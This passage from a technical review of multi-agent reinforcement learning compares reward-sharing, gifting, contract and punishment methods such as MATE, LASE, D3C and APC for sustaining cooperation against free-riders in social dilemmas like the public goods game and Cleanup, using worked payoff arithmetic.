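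In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators each gain $2x$, one token from the partner's thanks and one from its reply. A player that exploits a cooperator thanks it, which gives the cooperator $x$, and receives $-x$ in reply. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if $x$ is at least $(T-R)/3$ and at least $P-S$, where $R$ and $P$ are the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Phan and colleagues use the same payoffs as Yang and colleagues, for which $x$ must be at least 1, and they set it to 1. If the payoffs were ten times larger, a value of 1 would be too small. *MEDIATE* (2024), which extends MATE, calls the need to choose the token's value in advance a central limitation.

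Phan and colleagues ran each experiment 20 times. MATE did as well as LIO and LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, and better than the other methods in Coins with two and four agents. A version that compared each reward with the average so far, ignoring future rewards, ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents need to consider the long-term effects of their partners' actions, and LASE's value network also estimates these effects.

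They also let one agent depart from the protocol, for example by ignoring all tokens and learning selfishly. The group then earned less in four-player Coins, but still did better than selfish learners. In a 12-player version of Harvest, the group earned no less. These results are for whole groups, so we can't tell from them whether the agent gained by leaving the protocol. Agents using MATE also can't thank only the neighbours that helped. In Cleanup, an apple-eater that was doing well would send the same token to a cleaner and to an idle agent nearby.

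DRIVE replaces the fixed token with a difference in rewards. Suppose an agent that is doing at least as well as expected tells its neighbour that it has just received a reward of 3, and the neighbour has averaged 1. The neighbour reports a difference of −2, which lowers the first agent's reward to 1 and raises the neighbour's by 2. The transfers grow with the rewards in the game, so nobody has to choose their size. But agents have to reveal their rewards, and might lie about them. The method also responds to agents' rewards instead of their behaviour, so an idle agent that receives no reward gets the same transfer as a cleaner that receives none.

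LR2 agents rate their neighbours. Ren and colleagues placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played a two-player game with each of its four neighbours and used the same move against all of them. Every agent has a reputation between 0 and 1, a running average of its neighbours' ratings, and trains on

$$\beta\,r_i + (1-\beta)\,P_i\,r_i$$

where $r_i$ is its reward from the games, $P_i$ is its reputation and $\beta$ is the part of the reward that reputation can't affect. If $\beta$ is 0.5, an agent with no reputation loses half of its reward. Nobody receives the other half, so this is a fine that destroys reward and not a form of sharing. The fine also works the wrong way when rewards are negative. A cooperator surrounded by defectors feels its losses more strongly if it has a good reputation.

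Agents learn how to rate others by comparing their earnings from each neighbour with their average across all four. (The printed formula adds up these differences, which always gives zero, so the algorithm presumably uses them separately.) They also try to keep their ratings close to those that other agents give the same neighbour. Giving this agreement a little weight helped, but when the temptation to defect was strong, weighting it as heavily as earnings produced the least cooperation.

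In a prisoner's dilemma with $T$ at 1.3 and $S$ at −0.3, 98% of LR2 agents' moves were cooperative by the end of training. When agents could see reputations but their rewards did not depend on them, no moves were cooperative. In a milder version, with $T$ at 1.1 and $S$ at −0.1, 95% of moves were cooperative when agents had only the ability to see reputations. In further tests with $T$ between 1.30 and 1.37, defectors ended with reputations below 0.1, and cooperators formed clusters that protected them from defectors.

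The setting makes it easy to rate neighbours because each agent knows exactly how much it earned with each one. But in Cleanup, nothing about an apple shows whose work made it grow. LASE's value network has to estimate each partner's contribution from experience, and any error in that estimate directly affects the gifts.

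## Fixing the shares in advance

An agent that keeps adjusting its shares keeps changing what its partners can expect. LIO's apple-eater came to reward an agent for missing the waste, and a LASE agent gives a cooperative partner less as the partner becomes easier to predict. If agents settle their shares before play begins, each knows what it stands to receive, and no partner can manipulate the terms during play. A designer can also work out the least sharing that makes cooperation worthwhile. Tilbury and Radke's experiment offers some support, since its highest average reward came from new agents trained with fixed shares taken from another group.

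### How much sharing a game needs

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure how much weight players must give to the group before they will cooperate. They add a multiple of the group's total payoff to each player's own:

$$r_i = p_i + \alpha \sum_j p_j$$

The selfishness level is the smallest $\alpha$ at which some Nash equilibrium of the new game yields the highest possible total. It depends on how much a player would gain by abandoning the best outcome relative to how much the group would lose. In the four-player public goods game, a player that stops contributing gains 0.6 and the group loses 0.6, so the selfishness level is 1.

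Adding $\alpha$ times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff creates extra reward, but dividing every resulting payoff by $1+\alpha n$, where $n$ is the number of players, restores the original total. With $\alpha = 1$ and four players, each player then keeps 0.4 of its own payoff and passes 0.2 to each of the others.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, ask how much an agent can keep. Their self-interest level is the largest fraction of its own reward that each agent can retain while cooperation is still its best choice, whatever the others do. In the simplest version every agent keeps the same fraction $s$ and splits the rest equally among its co-players. It then trains on

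$$r'_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

In the public goods game, a contributor bears a fraction $s$ of its own loss of 0.6. It also receives a fraction $(1-s)/3$ of the 0.4 that each of the three others gains. Its objective changes by

$$-0.6s + 3 \times 0.4 \times \frac{1-s}{3} = 0.4 - s$$

Each agent must therefore give away more than 60% of its reward. With eight players and the same multiplier of 1.6, each would have to give away more than 80%, because a contribution would return only 0.2 to each player.

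Too little sharing can also produce partial cooperation. Suppose the four-player game multiplies the first half of each contribution by 2 and the second half by 1.6. An agent that keeps 0.45 of its reward will contribute only half of its unit.

The selfishness level requires only one good equilibrium, while Willis and colleagues' stricter test requires that cooperation always be best for each agent. The earlier cost-sharing game, with one facility costing 8 and another costing 1, has a selfishness level of 0 because using the cheap facility together is already an equilibrium. But altruism can keep the players at the expensive one, and the selfishness level doesn't measure that risk. The stricter test rules it out because agents that always do best by cooperating have no reason to settle on anything else.

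Adding a constant to every payoff leaves both levels unchanged, but it changes the price of anarchy. However, requiring the exact optimum can make a game look harder than it is. In the game with $\kappa$, where two players each choose a number, no finite $\alpha$ leads to the lowest total loss, so the selfishness level is infinite. But if each player keeps two thirds of its loss and passes one third to the other, both choose about 0.78 and lose 2.02 each, close to the lowest possible loss of 1.9.

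Willis and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the smallest transfers needed when agents can give different fractions of their reward to different partners. For example, suppose ten agents stand in a ring, and each can give up 1 unit of reward to give its right-hand neighbour 3. If every agent splits its transfers equally among the other nine, each can keep less than a quarter of its reward. If each agent instead shares only with the neighbour that can help it, each can keep almost three quarters, however large the ring is. In other games, even the best arrangement requires agents to share almost all their reward.

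### Estimating the level in video games

The exact calculation works only for small games. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the level by experiment in three games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments. Commons Harvest, which resembles HarvestPatch, and a version of Cleanup each have seven players. Externality Mushrooms has five, and some of its mushrooms reward the agent that eats them while others reward the rest of the group.

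The researchers first trained selfish agents, adding players one at a time. They then introduced sharing and increased it in stages of 9,000 episodes each, over five training runs. Starting from selfish habits made the test harder, so if agents abandoned those habits, cooperation was probably the only stable outcome of learning. The estimate is the largest $s$ at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total at any $s$.

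| Fraction each agent keeps | Commons Harvest, group total | Cleanup, group total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. The jump in Commons Harvest is clear, but the Cleanup estimate depends on the statistical threshold. The total at 0.29 was worse than the best total with a p-value of 0.06, and the researchers treated p-values below 0.1 as significant. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the estimate would have been at least 0.29.

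Agents in both games therefore had to give away around 70% or more of their reward for sharing to work. Giving away less was enough when agents had learned the game alone and had no selfish habits to overcome. Those agents also learned to cooperate at a value of $s$ slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. In both games they did best at the estimated level, better than when all agents trained on the group's total reward. The researchers suggest that agents learn more easily when their own actions still have a visible effect on their reward.

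In Externality Mushrooms, sharing slightly reduced the group's total. When the researchers mixed cooperative and selfish agents, the total was highest with one selfish agent, so the game did not meet their definition of a social dilemma. Agents generally did better for themselves by eating the mushrooms that benefit everyone, because more of those mushrooms then grew back. Selfish learners missed this unless they had practised in smaller groups first. When selfish learners do poorly, the cause may therefore be a failure to learn rather than their incentives, as in the small version of Cleanup that Yang and colleagues used.

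### Commitments and contracts

Willis and colleagues propose that agents use these numbers as the terms of a commitment, in which each agent promises the others fixed fractions of its future reward before the game starts. Willis and Luck had already proposed such commitments in *Resolving social dilemmas through reward transfer commitments* (2023). That paper used a qualitative method, which the 2025 paper replaces with a measured threshold.

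In the public goods game, if all four agents sign, they all contribute and end with 1.6 each, since their transfers cancel out. A single decision before play is also simpler than transferring reward for particular actions, which requires an agent to decide how much it would transfer for every combination of actions in every situation. The agents don't need to know one another or play repeatedly, but they need transferable rewards and a way to make the promise binding. Willis and colleagues don't specify how to enforce it, but mention reputation and legal contracts as possibilities.

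*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets agents agree on transfers of reward that depend on what happens in the game. One agent proposes a contract, and every other agent can veto it. If all accept, the environment transfers the reward whenever the contract's conditions apply, so no agent can withhold it.

A contract for the public goods game might require any player that keeps its unit to pay 0.7 to the others. Keeping the unit would then gain 0.6 and cost 0.7, so all four would contribute. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can see the whole state of the game and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total. (In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent relies on a threat that it would not carry out.)

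The theorem doesn't guarantee a fair division. Without a contract each player gets 1, so the proposer can demand almost 0.6 from each of the other three in return for an agreement that everyone contributes. The proposer would then end up with nearly 3.4 and the others with barely more than 1. If several agents can make proposals, the best total is no longer guaranteed.

The experiments covered five games, including single-move dilemmas and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. Agents with contracts achieved higher total rewards than selfish learners without them. But the researchers chose a suitable kind of contract for each game, so the agents had to learn only how much reward to transfer and whether to accept the contract. In Cleanup, the contract transfers reward to an agent for the waste it removes. The researchers had already identified the cooperative act, which is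 much of what LASE's value network has to learn.

Agents may be able to keep agreements without an enforcer. In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han (2023) model a reputation system based only on what players do after making a joint commitment. Players who keep their commitments gain trust, and others can choose their partners. This can prevent free-riding even when the same players don't meet repeatedly. The terms of each agreement may be fixed, but the choice of partners still depends on their past conduct.

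### A fixed preference for fairness

A designer can also fix a caring weight. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, give each agent the objective

$$\log r_i + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \log r_j$$

Because of the logarithms, a loss matters more to an agent that has little. Agents with this objective therefore care about how reward is divided as well as how much there is. In a two-player dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if

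$$\alpha \ge \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

where $R$, $T$ and $S$ are the payoffs from mutual cooperation, lone defection and lone cooperation, as before. All payoffs must be positive. For the threshold to be no higher than 1, $TS$ must also be no larger than $R^2$. If $T$ is no larger than $R$, as in a stag hunt, no altruism is necessary.

Yang and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma has no positive payoffs, so the formula applies only after a constant is added to every payoff. Adding 4 gives a threshold of about 0.26, but adding 10 gives 0.42. If each player instead added $\alpha$ times its partner's plain payoff to its own, the threshold would be 0.5 in both cases. The logarithms therefore make cooperation look easier to sustain, by an amount that depends on an arbitrary baseline. With logarithms and 4 added, mutual defection also remains an equilibrium until $\alpha$ reaches 1,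 whereas with plain payoffs it stops being one above 0.5.

Xu and colleagues tested the objective with seven agents in Cleanup. With $\alpha$ at 1, the group ate about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, compared with about 40 when agents maximised the group's total reward. Only two of the agents maximising total reward learned to harvest. With the more stable of the two learning algorithms, intermediate weights worked better still, and 0.7 worked best.

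The comparison covers one game, in which apples grew back so quickly that seven agents hardly had to compete for them. The researchers also have no proof that the algorithms converge. Every agent in a group had the same $\alpha$, so the results don't show what happens when a fair-minded agent meets a selfish one.

### When a committed preference pays

An owner would give its agent such a preference only if the agent did better with it. Economists have studied whether players do better with such preferences, using models in which a player's preferences determine its actions and its material payoff determines whether those preferences spread through the population.

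Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is Altruism Evolutionarily Stable?*, found that altruism can survive if players see each other's preferences and one player's effort encourages the other's. Suppose each player chooses an effort $x$ and receives $x(10 + ky - x)$, where $y$ is the partner's effort. If $k$ is 0.5, two selfish players get 44.4 each. If one player's objective adds 0.2 times its partner's payoff to its own, the partner expects more effort from this player and works harder too. The altruist then gets 44.6 and the selfish partner gets 45.7. If the partner can't see the preference, it doesn't respond, and the altruist gets only 44.3.

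If $k$ is −0.5, each player's effort harms the other. An altruist reduces its effort to spare its partner, but the partner then increases its own, and the altruist's payoff falls from 16.0 to about 15.9. Bester and Güth's result therefore depends on how partners respond as well as on what they can see. In the public goods game, seeing an altruist in the group gives a selfish player no reason to contribute, so unconditional altruism doesn't benefit the altruist even when everyone can see it.

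Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allowed players to have any preferences, including ones that lead them to treat different types of partner differently. When players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. Otherwise a few newcomers could cooperate with one another, treat everyone else as the existing players do, and earn more than the existing players. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. A player that cared only about its own payoff could exploit any cooperators without being recognised.

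Dekel and colleagues found that these conclusions mostly hold when agents can almost always or almost never observe each other's preferences. The exception is that even a slight chance of observing them can destabilize some inefficient equilibria.

This gives sharing weights an advantage over caring weights. D3C agents tell one another their shares, and a share affects a learning partner's reward even if the partner doesn't know the rule. A caring weight like Xu and colleagues' is part of an agent's internal objective. The agent's owner would have to convince others that the weight is real, and a selfish agent's owner could make the same claim.

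### Partners outside the agreement

Defenders of adaptive shares can reply that the smallest share is enough only if everyone signs. Suppose three players in the public goods game keep 0.4 of their payoff and pass 0.2 to each co-player, while the fourth does not sign. Contributing lowers a signatory's objective by 0.08, because the fourth player gains from the contribution and passes nothing back. The signatories therefore stop contributing. They end with 0.8 each, and the fourth player ends with 1.6, the same as it would have had if everyone had signed and contributed.

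The three could restore their own incentive to contribute by keeping less than about 0.31 of their rewards, but this makes free-riding more profitable for the fourth player. If they keep 0.3, they end with 0.92 each and the fourth gets 3.04. The three would have done better without any agreement, and they cannot stop sharing their rewards.

A contract can require unanimity, as Christoffersen and colleagues' does. If a refusal would really make the other three players give up on sharing, a player should sign, because it would get 1 instead of 1.6 by refusing. But the other three could gain by signing a smaller agreement to share only with one another, since each would then contribute and end with 1.2 instead of 1. The fourth player would get 2.2, more than it would get by joining, so it should refuse if it expects the others to go ahead without it.

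The advance agreement can also give shares only to those who contribute. For example, the three could commit before the game to the earlier rule of passing a quarter of their payoff to each contributor. A fixed fraction for every co-player, however, also rewards defectors. In Willis and colleagues' Cleanup experiment, one agent became a full-time cleaner and got its reward from its share of the others' apples. An idle agent would have been entitled to the same fractions.

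Sharing reward only with contributors requires someone to specify in advance what counts as contributing, and the terms have to suit the game the agents end up playing. If the multiplier in the public goods game fell from 1.6 to 1.2, agents would contribute only if they kept less than 0.3 of their own reward, instead of less than 0.4, so a group that had committed to keeping 0.35 would stop contributing. In a video game, finding the new level would require retraining the whole group at one level of sharing after another. Adaptive agents avoid these requirements, but they have to judge their partners correctly while they are still learning.

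## Whether free-riders lose their share while cooperators keep theirs

An agent can stop sharing reward with a free-rider without changing what it gives anyone else, because each sharing weight applies to a single partner. But a free-rider may also benefit from other agents' cooperation, and they can withhold that benefit only if it is excludable. In Cleanup it isn't, so a free-rider can still eat the apples that grow because other agents cleaned the river.

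### Cooperating only with cooperators

Gemp and colleagues prove that D3C agents in a prisoner's dilemma can go on cooperating with one another even if some of the other players always defect. In their version of the game with three players, player 1's loss is

$$f_1 = x_{12}^2 + x_{13}^2 + (1-x_{21})^2 + (1-x_{31})^2 + x_{23}^2 + x_{32}^2$$

where $x_{ij}$ is player $i$'s level of cooperation towards player $j$. Player 1 pays for its own cooperation and loses when the others fail to cooperate with it. It also loses when they cooperate with each other. Players 2 and 3 have losses of the same form, which give these results:

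| Situation | Loss of player 1 | Loss of player 2 | Loss of player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone defects | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Everyone cooperates at 1/3, the best level for the group | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Player 1 defects, and the others still cooperate with everyone at 1/3 | 1.11 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Player 1 defects, and the others cooperate only with each other, at 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Player 1 gains by defecting as long as the other two keep cooperating with it. Once they stop, its loss rises from 1.11 to 2.5, and it would have done better to cooperate. Players 2 and 3 lose 1.5 each, more than when all three cooperated but less than when nobody did. They also cooperate more with each other than before. Player 1 shares none of its loss with them, so they have no reason to consider how their cooperation affects Player 1.

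The result holds for larger groups too. If $m$ of $n$ players defect, each D3C agent loses

$$m + \frac{(n-m-1)^2}{n-m}$$

which is less than the $n-1$ it would lose if everyone defected, provided there are at least two D3C agents. With one defector in a group of ten, each D3C agent loses 8.11, barely more than the 8.1 it would lose if all ten cooperated. The defector loses 9.89.

This game is unusually hard on defectors. The other two players' cooperation with each other causes 0.5 of player 1's loss of 2.5, whereas in most social dilemmas it would not harm an outsider. Without that harm, player 1 would still lose 2, the same as if nobody cooperated, because each of the others directs its cooperation at one partner and player 1 gets none of it.

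Gemp and colleagues write in the main text that they consider experiments with partial participation, but the appendix they refer to contains only this proof. The proof holds the defectors' strategies fixed and assumes that the D3C agents reach the lowest total loss for their own group. It therefore does not show whether D3C's trial-and-error version would find suitable shares, or how a defector that learns would respond.

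A defector might start to cooperate if it learned from the losses other players passed to it. For example, if players 2 and 3 each pass a third of their loss to player 1, and player 1 trains on those losses as well as its own, its best choice is to cooperate with each of them at a level of 0.2.

Other games also let agents direct their cooperation at one partner. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a paper about agents built on language models, analyses a repeated donation game in which one agent can give up a reward of $c$ to give another a reward of $b$. Every agent helps its current partner unless someone has publicly reported that partner for refusing to help. According to the paper's proof, no agent gains by departing from this rule if the weight it gives to reward one round later is at least $c/b$. For example, if $c$ is 1 and $b$ is 3, a weight of one third is enough. The proof relies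 on recipients reporting truthfully.

Agents can also exclude defectors by choosing whom to play with. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* describes earlier work in which partner selection let agents seek out cooperative players and avoid or retaliate against defectors. This works only if agents can stop interacting with defectors, which they can't do in Cleanup because every agent uses the same river and field.

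### When everyone benefits from a contribution

In the four-player public goods game, each contribution gives all four players the same amount, so players can't direct their contributions at particular partners. By the same arithmetic as before, three contributors who share equally with a free-rider end with 0.9 each, while the free-rider gets 3.1. If the contributors share only among themselves, they end with 1.2 each and the free-rider still gets 2.2.

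When the three cooperators share with the free-rider, it gains 2.1 compared with a group in which nobody contributes. It gets 1.2 of this from the pot and 0.9 from the cooperators' shares. The cooperators can withhold only the 0.9, but withholding it is enough to make their cooperation worthwhile again.

The free-rider still does better than anyone else. It would get only 1.6 if it contributed and shared like the others, so losing its shares gives it no reason to change. The other three keep cooperating, but the free-rider also benefits from what they put in the pot.

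Cooperation also depends on how many players cooperate. A player who contributes gives up 1 unit, and every player receives 0.4. Three players who share their payoffs equally get back a total of 1.2 units from each contribution, but two get back only 0.8. If a second player stops contributing and sharing, the remaining two do better by keeping their units, even if they give the free-riders nothing.

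More generally, a contribution gives a group of $k$ sharers a net gain if $kr/n$ is greater than 1, where $n$ is the number of players and $r$ is the multiplier. In a game with eight players and the same multiplier of 1.6, at least six must share, so the group can tolerate two free-riders. A higher multiplier lets a group tolerate more free-riders. If the multiplier in the four-player game were 3, each contribution would return 0.75 to every player, and two sharers would be enough.

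Cleanup has the same problem. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) studied people playing Cleanup in groups of five. It found that a lone free-rider among four contributors earned more than a contributor in a group where all five contributed. Hughes and colleagues had found the same pattern with learning agents.

The pattern is common in other video games used for this research. *SocialJax* (2025), which describes a collection of such games, mixed agents trained on the group's reward with agents trained on their own. Once enough agents cooperated, the others could usually earn more by defecting.

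*SocialJax* also warns that free-riding can appear when all the agents train on the group's total reward, because an agent may learn to let the others do the work. The idle agent has the same objective as its partners, so it isn't deliberately exploiting them.

### Paying a free-rider to contribute

The three contributors could also pay the free-rider to contribute. A fourth contribution would cost the free-rider 0.6 and give the other three 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total, so any payment between 0.6 and 1.2 would leave all four players better off. If the three paid 0.7 between them, they would end with about 1.37 each instead of 1.2, and the free-rider would end with 2.3 instead of 2.2.

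But the payment leaves the free-rider with much more than any player who contributed from the start, which encourages others to hold out too. The group can afford to pay one holdout, but if two players held out, the other two would have to pay them more than 1.2 in total. After also contributing their own units, those two would have less than 1 each, which is worse than if nobody had contributed.

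LASE's gifts, which reward a partner for doing better than expected, could work similarly. Suppose three LASE agents always contribute, and the fourth player is a selfish learner that counts gifts as reward. If the three expect it to contribute with probability $p$, their gifts under LASE's formula total $1.6(1-p)$ when it contributes and zero when it doesn't. The gifts exceed the 0.6 it loses by contributing only if $p$ is below 0.625.

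If all the agents consider only their immediate payoffs and the predictions are accurate, the selfish learner should end up contributing about five times in eight. It would then average 2.2, the same as if it never contributed. The LASE agents would average about 1.33 each, compared with 1.2 if the selfish learner never contributed. Its contributions would therefore help them somewhat, but it would still earn far more than they do.

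Fines can discourage free-riding without rewarding agents for refusing to cooperate. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduces an algorithm, APC, that lets agents fine individual partners. Each agent learns which of a partner's actions would most reduce its own reward, treats those actions as defections, and imposes larger fines for more harmful ones. The fining agent also loses reward, so a fine destroys reward instead of transferring it between agents.

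Tang and colleagues test APC in a public goods game with five players and a multiplier of 3. A player loses 0.4 by contributing, so fines of slightly more than 0.1 from each of the other four players should make contributing worthwhile. In their experiments, fines of 0.3 or more led to full cooperation at every cost to the punisher they tried, from 0 to 1.4. Fines of 0.2 did so only when that cost was 0.4 or less.

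In the four-player game, each of the three contributors would have to fine the free-rider slightly more than 0.2. Suppose they each fine it 0.25, at a cost of 0.25 to themselves. The free-rider then gets 1.45, less than the 1.6 it would get by contributing, so a free-rider that learns should start to contribute. Until it does, the other three get only 0.95 each, which is less than they would get if nobody contributed.

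APC reduces punishment that doesn't work. An agent divides its experience into periods and checks whether a partner defected less often in each one. If fines failed in three quarters of the earlier periods, the agent punishes only about a quarter of that partner's defections. This protects the punisher, but a free-rider that never responds to fines can eventually keep most of its gains.

Tang and colleagues' main results come from groups in which every agent uses APC. Those groups almost reached the maximum total reward in the snowdrift game. Removing the adaptive probability lowered the total only from 119.6 to 119.5. But that total doesn't subtract fines or the reward agents give up to impose them, so it could not show how much an agent saves by giving up on a partner that doesn't respond.

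### Whether learned shares differ between partners

In all these examples, the agents must treat a free-rider differently from their other partners. Gemp and colleagues give one example in which D3C agents learn different shares for different partners. Four candidates belong to two parties, which compete in an election that only one party can win. Candidates can run negative advertisements against members of their own party, which hurts the party in the later election. The candidates within each party therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, while one party's gain is the other's loss.

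All four candidates used D3C and started with negative advertising. After 1,000 training steps, the mixing matrix was approximately

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.46 & 0.46 & 0.04 & 0.04 \\ 0.46 & 0.46 & 0.04 & 0.04 \\ 0.04 & 0.04 & 0.46 & 0.46 \\ 0.04 & 0.04 & 0.46 & 0.46 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each candidate kept 46% of its own loss, passed 46% to the other member of its party and gave about 4% to each rival, so members of the same party had almost the same objective. Gemp and colleagues regard them as a team and point out that a method that sends everyone the same gift could not find such teams.

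They also checked whether the parties were still competing. When one side's gain is the other's loss, learning agents tend to keep adjusting to each other in cycles, and the equations for the trained candidates still showed this tendency. It would have disappeared if all four had minimised the total loss.

The example shows that agents can learn to share mainly with those whose cooperation helps them, without being told who is on which team. But the rivals were not free-riders, since all four candidates used the same algorithm and shared their losses. The candidates also kept sharing with their rivals. D3C agents normally start by giving each of three partners about 0.3%, so if these candidates started the same way, they ended up sharing more with their rivals than they had at first.

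Kong and colleagues tested LASE with a free-rider in Cleanup by placing one LASE agent with three partners that followed fixed rules. One partner always cleaned, another, the free-rider, always went for apples, and the third acted at random. In five runs, the LASE agent gave the largest share of its reward to the cleaner, a smaller share to the random agent and the smallest to the free-rider. Kong and colleagues conclude that LASE stops giving to agents that constantly exploit it.

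This is the most direct evidence that a free-rider loses its share while a cooperator keeps receiving one. The cooperator's continued share is somewhat surprising, because an agent that always cleans should become easy to predict and receive smaller gifts. Its share may have stayed high because a LASE agent predicts what its partner will do from what it would do itself, so an agent that mostly eats apples would keep underestimating how often its partner cleans.

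None of the partners could learn, so the gifts had no effect on what they did. The cleaner would have cleaned without gifts, and a selfish agent in the same group could have eaten the apples without sharing any reward. The experiment tests whether a LASE agent recognises the cleaner, but not whether sharing with it is worthwhile. Only one agent shared, so the experiment also cannot show how a free-rider affects sharing among cooperators.

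### One LASE agent among selfish learners

Kong and colleagues also trained a LASE agent in Cleanup with three selfish learners, which could respond to its gifts. One of the three began to clean, and the others ate the apples. The group's total reward rose to about the level it reached when an agent that cared about everyone's reward took the LASE agent's place.

The cleaner gave up little by accepting this role. Selfish learners on their own earn almost nothing in Cleanup, so even a small share of the LASE agent's apples was an improvement.

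The same method would fail in the four-player public goods game with only one LASE agent, although three might persuade a selfish learner to contribute. A LASE agent can give each of its three partners at most a third of its reward. If it kept its own unit and one partner contributed, it would have 1.4 and could give that partner no more than 0.47, which is less than the 0.6 the partner loses by contributing. The method's success in Cleanup depends partly on how little the cleaner had to give up.

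The two selfish learners that ate apples were free-riders, because they neither cleaned nor gave anything to the cleaner. Kong and colleagues report how much each agent earned and how much waste it removed, but not how much the LASE agent gave to each partner, so it's unclear whether the free-riders lost their shares of its reward. Even if they did, they could still eat the apples. Only the LASE agent gave the cleaner some of its reward, but all three apple-eaters benefited from the cleaning.

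The incentive also depended on the selfish learners counting gifts as reward. If an owner trained an agent only on its reward from the game, the agent would have no reason to start cleaning for the LASE agent. Kong and colleagues raise the related question, for future research, of what would happen if agents could refuse gifts.

In a repeat of the experiment, an agent that maximised the group's total reward replaced the LASE agent. It did all the cleaning and earned nothing, while the three selfish learners ate the apples. The group did about as well as with LASE. In the public goods game, such an agent would also be the only contributor, ending with 0.4 while the other players had 1.4 each.

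Kong and colleagues therefore consider LASE, which makes cleaning worthwhile for a partner, both more efficient and safer. However, they do not say how many runs this comparison used, so it's hard to know how reliably LASE can get a partner to clean.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) found that when agents care about one another's rewards, the most productive arrangements often leave one agent with almost nothing. Their agents cannot see one another's rewards. Each learns what it would earn in a given situation and uses this to estimate how well the others are doing.

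Mohamed and colleagues also let agents keep a record of everyone's estimated rewards across episodes. An agent that has been ahead then gives less weight to its own gains. In Escape Room, where pulling the lever lowers an agent's own reward, the agents began to take turns pulling it instead of leaving it to the same ones every time.

One version of the method also changes the weight an agent gives each partner, making it positive if the partner is behind and negative if the partner is ahead. If a free-rider has eaten more apples than everyone else, the other agents would therefore give its further gains a negative weight. But the weight depends only on earnings, so it doesn't distinguish an idle agent from a cleaner if both earn nothing.

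A cooperative agent can be worth having even if its selfish partners gain more. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) studied devices that manage consumers' electricity use, some of which had an extra reward that encourages cooperation. In some settings, a device without this reward had an advantage over one with it. But when at least one device in a pair had the reward, both had lower costs than devices in a pair where neither had it.

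The same reasoning could apply to the LASE agent in Cleanup. Its owner does better if the agent gives up some reward to get the cleaning done and eats some apples than if nobody cleans. The owner would do better still if another agent gave up the reward instead, so an owner may hesitate to adopt LASE if others might adopt it first.

### Free-riders that learn among several cooperative agents

Kong and colleagues tested a single LASE agent with partners that don't share. To see whether cooperation survives among several agents that adjust their shares, researchers would have to add a free-rider to a group of them. The free-rider should also be able to learn, since it might discover that an occasional helpful action earns gifts or that its partners tolerate some free-riding. As of October 2026, researchers do not appear to have published such a test.

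Phan and colleagues came close to testing whether free-riders lose their share when they had one agent in a MATE group ignore its tokens and learn selfishly. But MATE agents send tokens of a fixed size instead of adjusting their shares, and the results don't show whether the selfish agent did better than the others.

The closest recent test, *Learning to Contest* (2026), studies fairness among six agents. It trained the agents with up to four defectors in their group, then trained free-riders to gain as much as they could from the resulting policy. It measured the free-riders' success with a ratio, where 1 means that free-riding brought no advantage.

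A lone free-rider did best, with ratios between 1.13 and 1.60 depending on the conditions. When two or more free-riders worked together, the ratio fell towards 1. According to the paper, this is because a larger group of defectors leaves less cooperation to exploit. The pattern is the same in the public goods game, where one free-rider can get 2.2 if the other three players contribute, but two free-riders may cause the remaining players to stop, in which case everyone gets 1.

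A ratio near 1 can therefore mean that the agents have protected themselves well, or only that little is left for free-riders to take. In the public goods game, two free-riders would gain nothing, but their partners would have lost the benefits of cooperation too. A test of reward sharing would need to measure what the cooperators earn as well as what the free-riders gain.

*Learning to Contest* also compared three ways of training the agents against defectors. The agents faced either a single defector that learned alongside them, a population of four defectors, or a collection that included defectors from earlier in training. The three methods gave similar results, with an average ratio of about 1.48 under one set of conditions and between 1.18 and 1.46 under another.

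These agents don't share reward, so their results provide little evidence about whether D3C or LASE would resist the same free-riders. But researchers could use the experiment's design to test either algorithm. They could train several agents to adjust their shares, then train a free-rider against them and measure both the reward it receives from others and what it earns from the game. In Cleanup, they would also need to compare the free-rider's total reward with what it would get by cleaning, because free-riding could still bring more reward even if the other agents shared nothing with it.

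## Whether withdrawal spreads and whether partners can exploit the rule

When an agent stops sharing with a free-rider, other cooperators may withdraw their own shares too, either because they lose reward as a result or because they mistake an accident for free-riding. A partner may also learn how the agent sets its shares and then cooperate only as much as it must to keep receiving them.

### D3C's lapses in Coins

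D3C pairs in Coins sometimes went back to taking each other's coins after learning not to. In one run that Gemp and colleagues show in detail, both agents started by keeping 90% of their reward and learned to cooperate. Then both became more selfish at about the same time and took more of each other's coins, before learning to cooperate again. Similar swings appeared under various settings.

The lapses look like retaliation, in which one agent withdraws because the other has. To test this, Gemp and colleagues measured each agent's selfishness as

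$$\ln\frac{A_{ii}}{A_{ji}}$$

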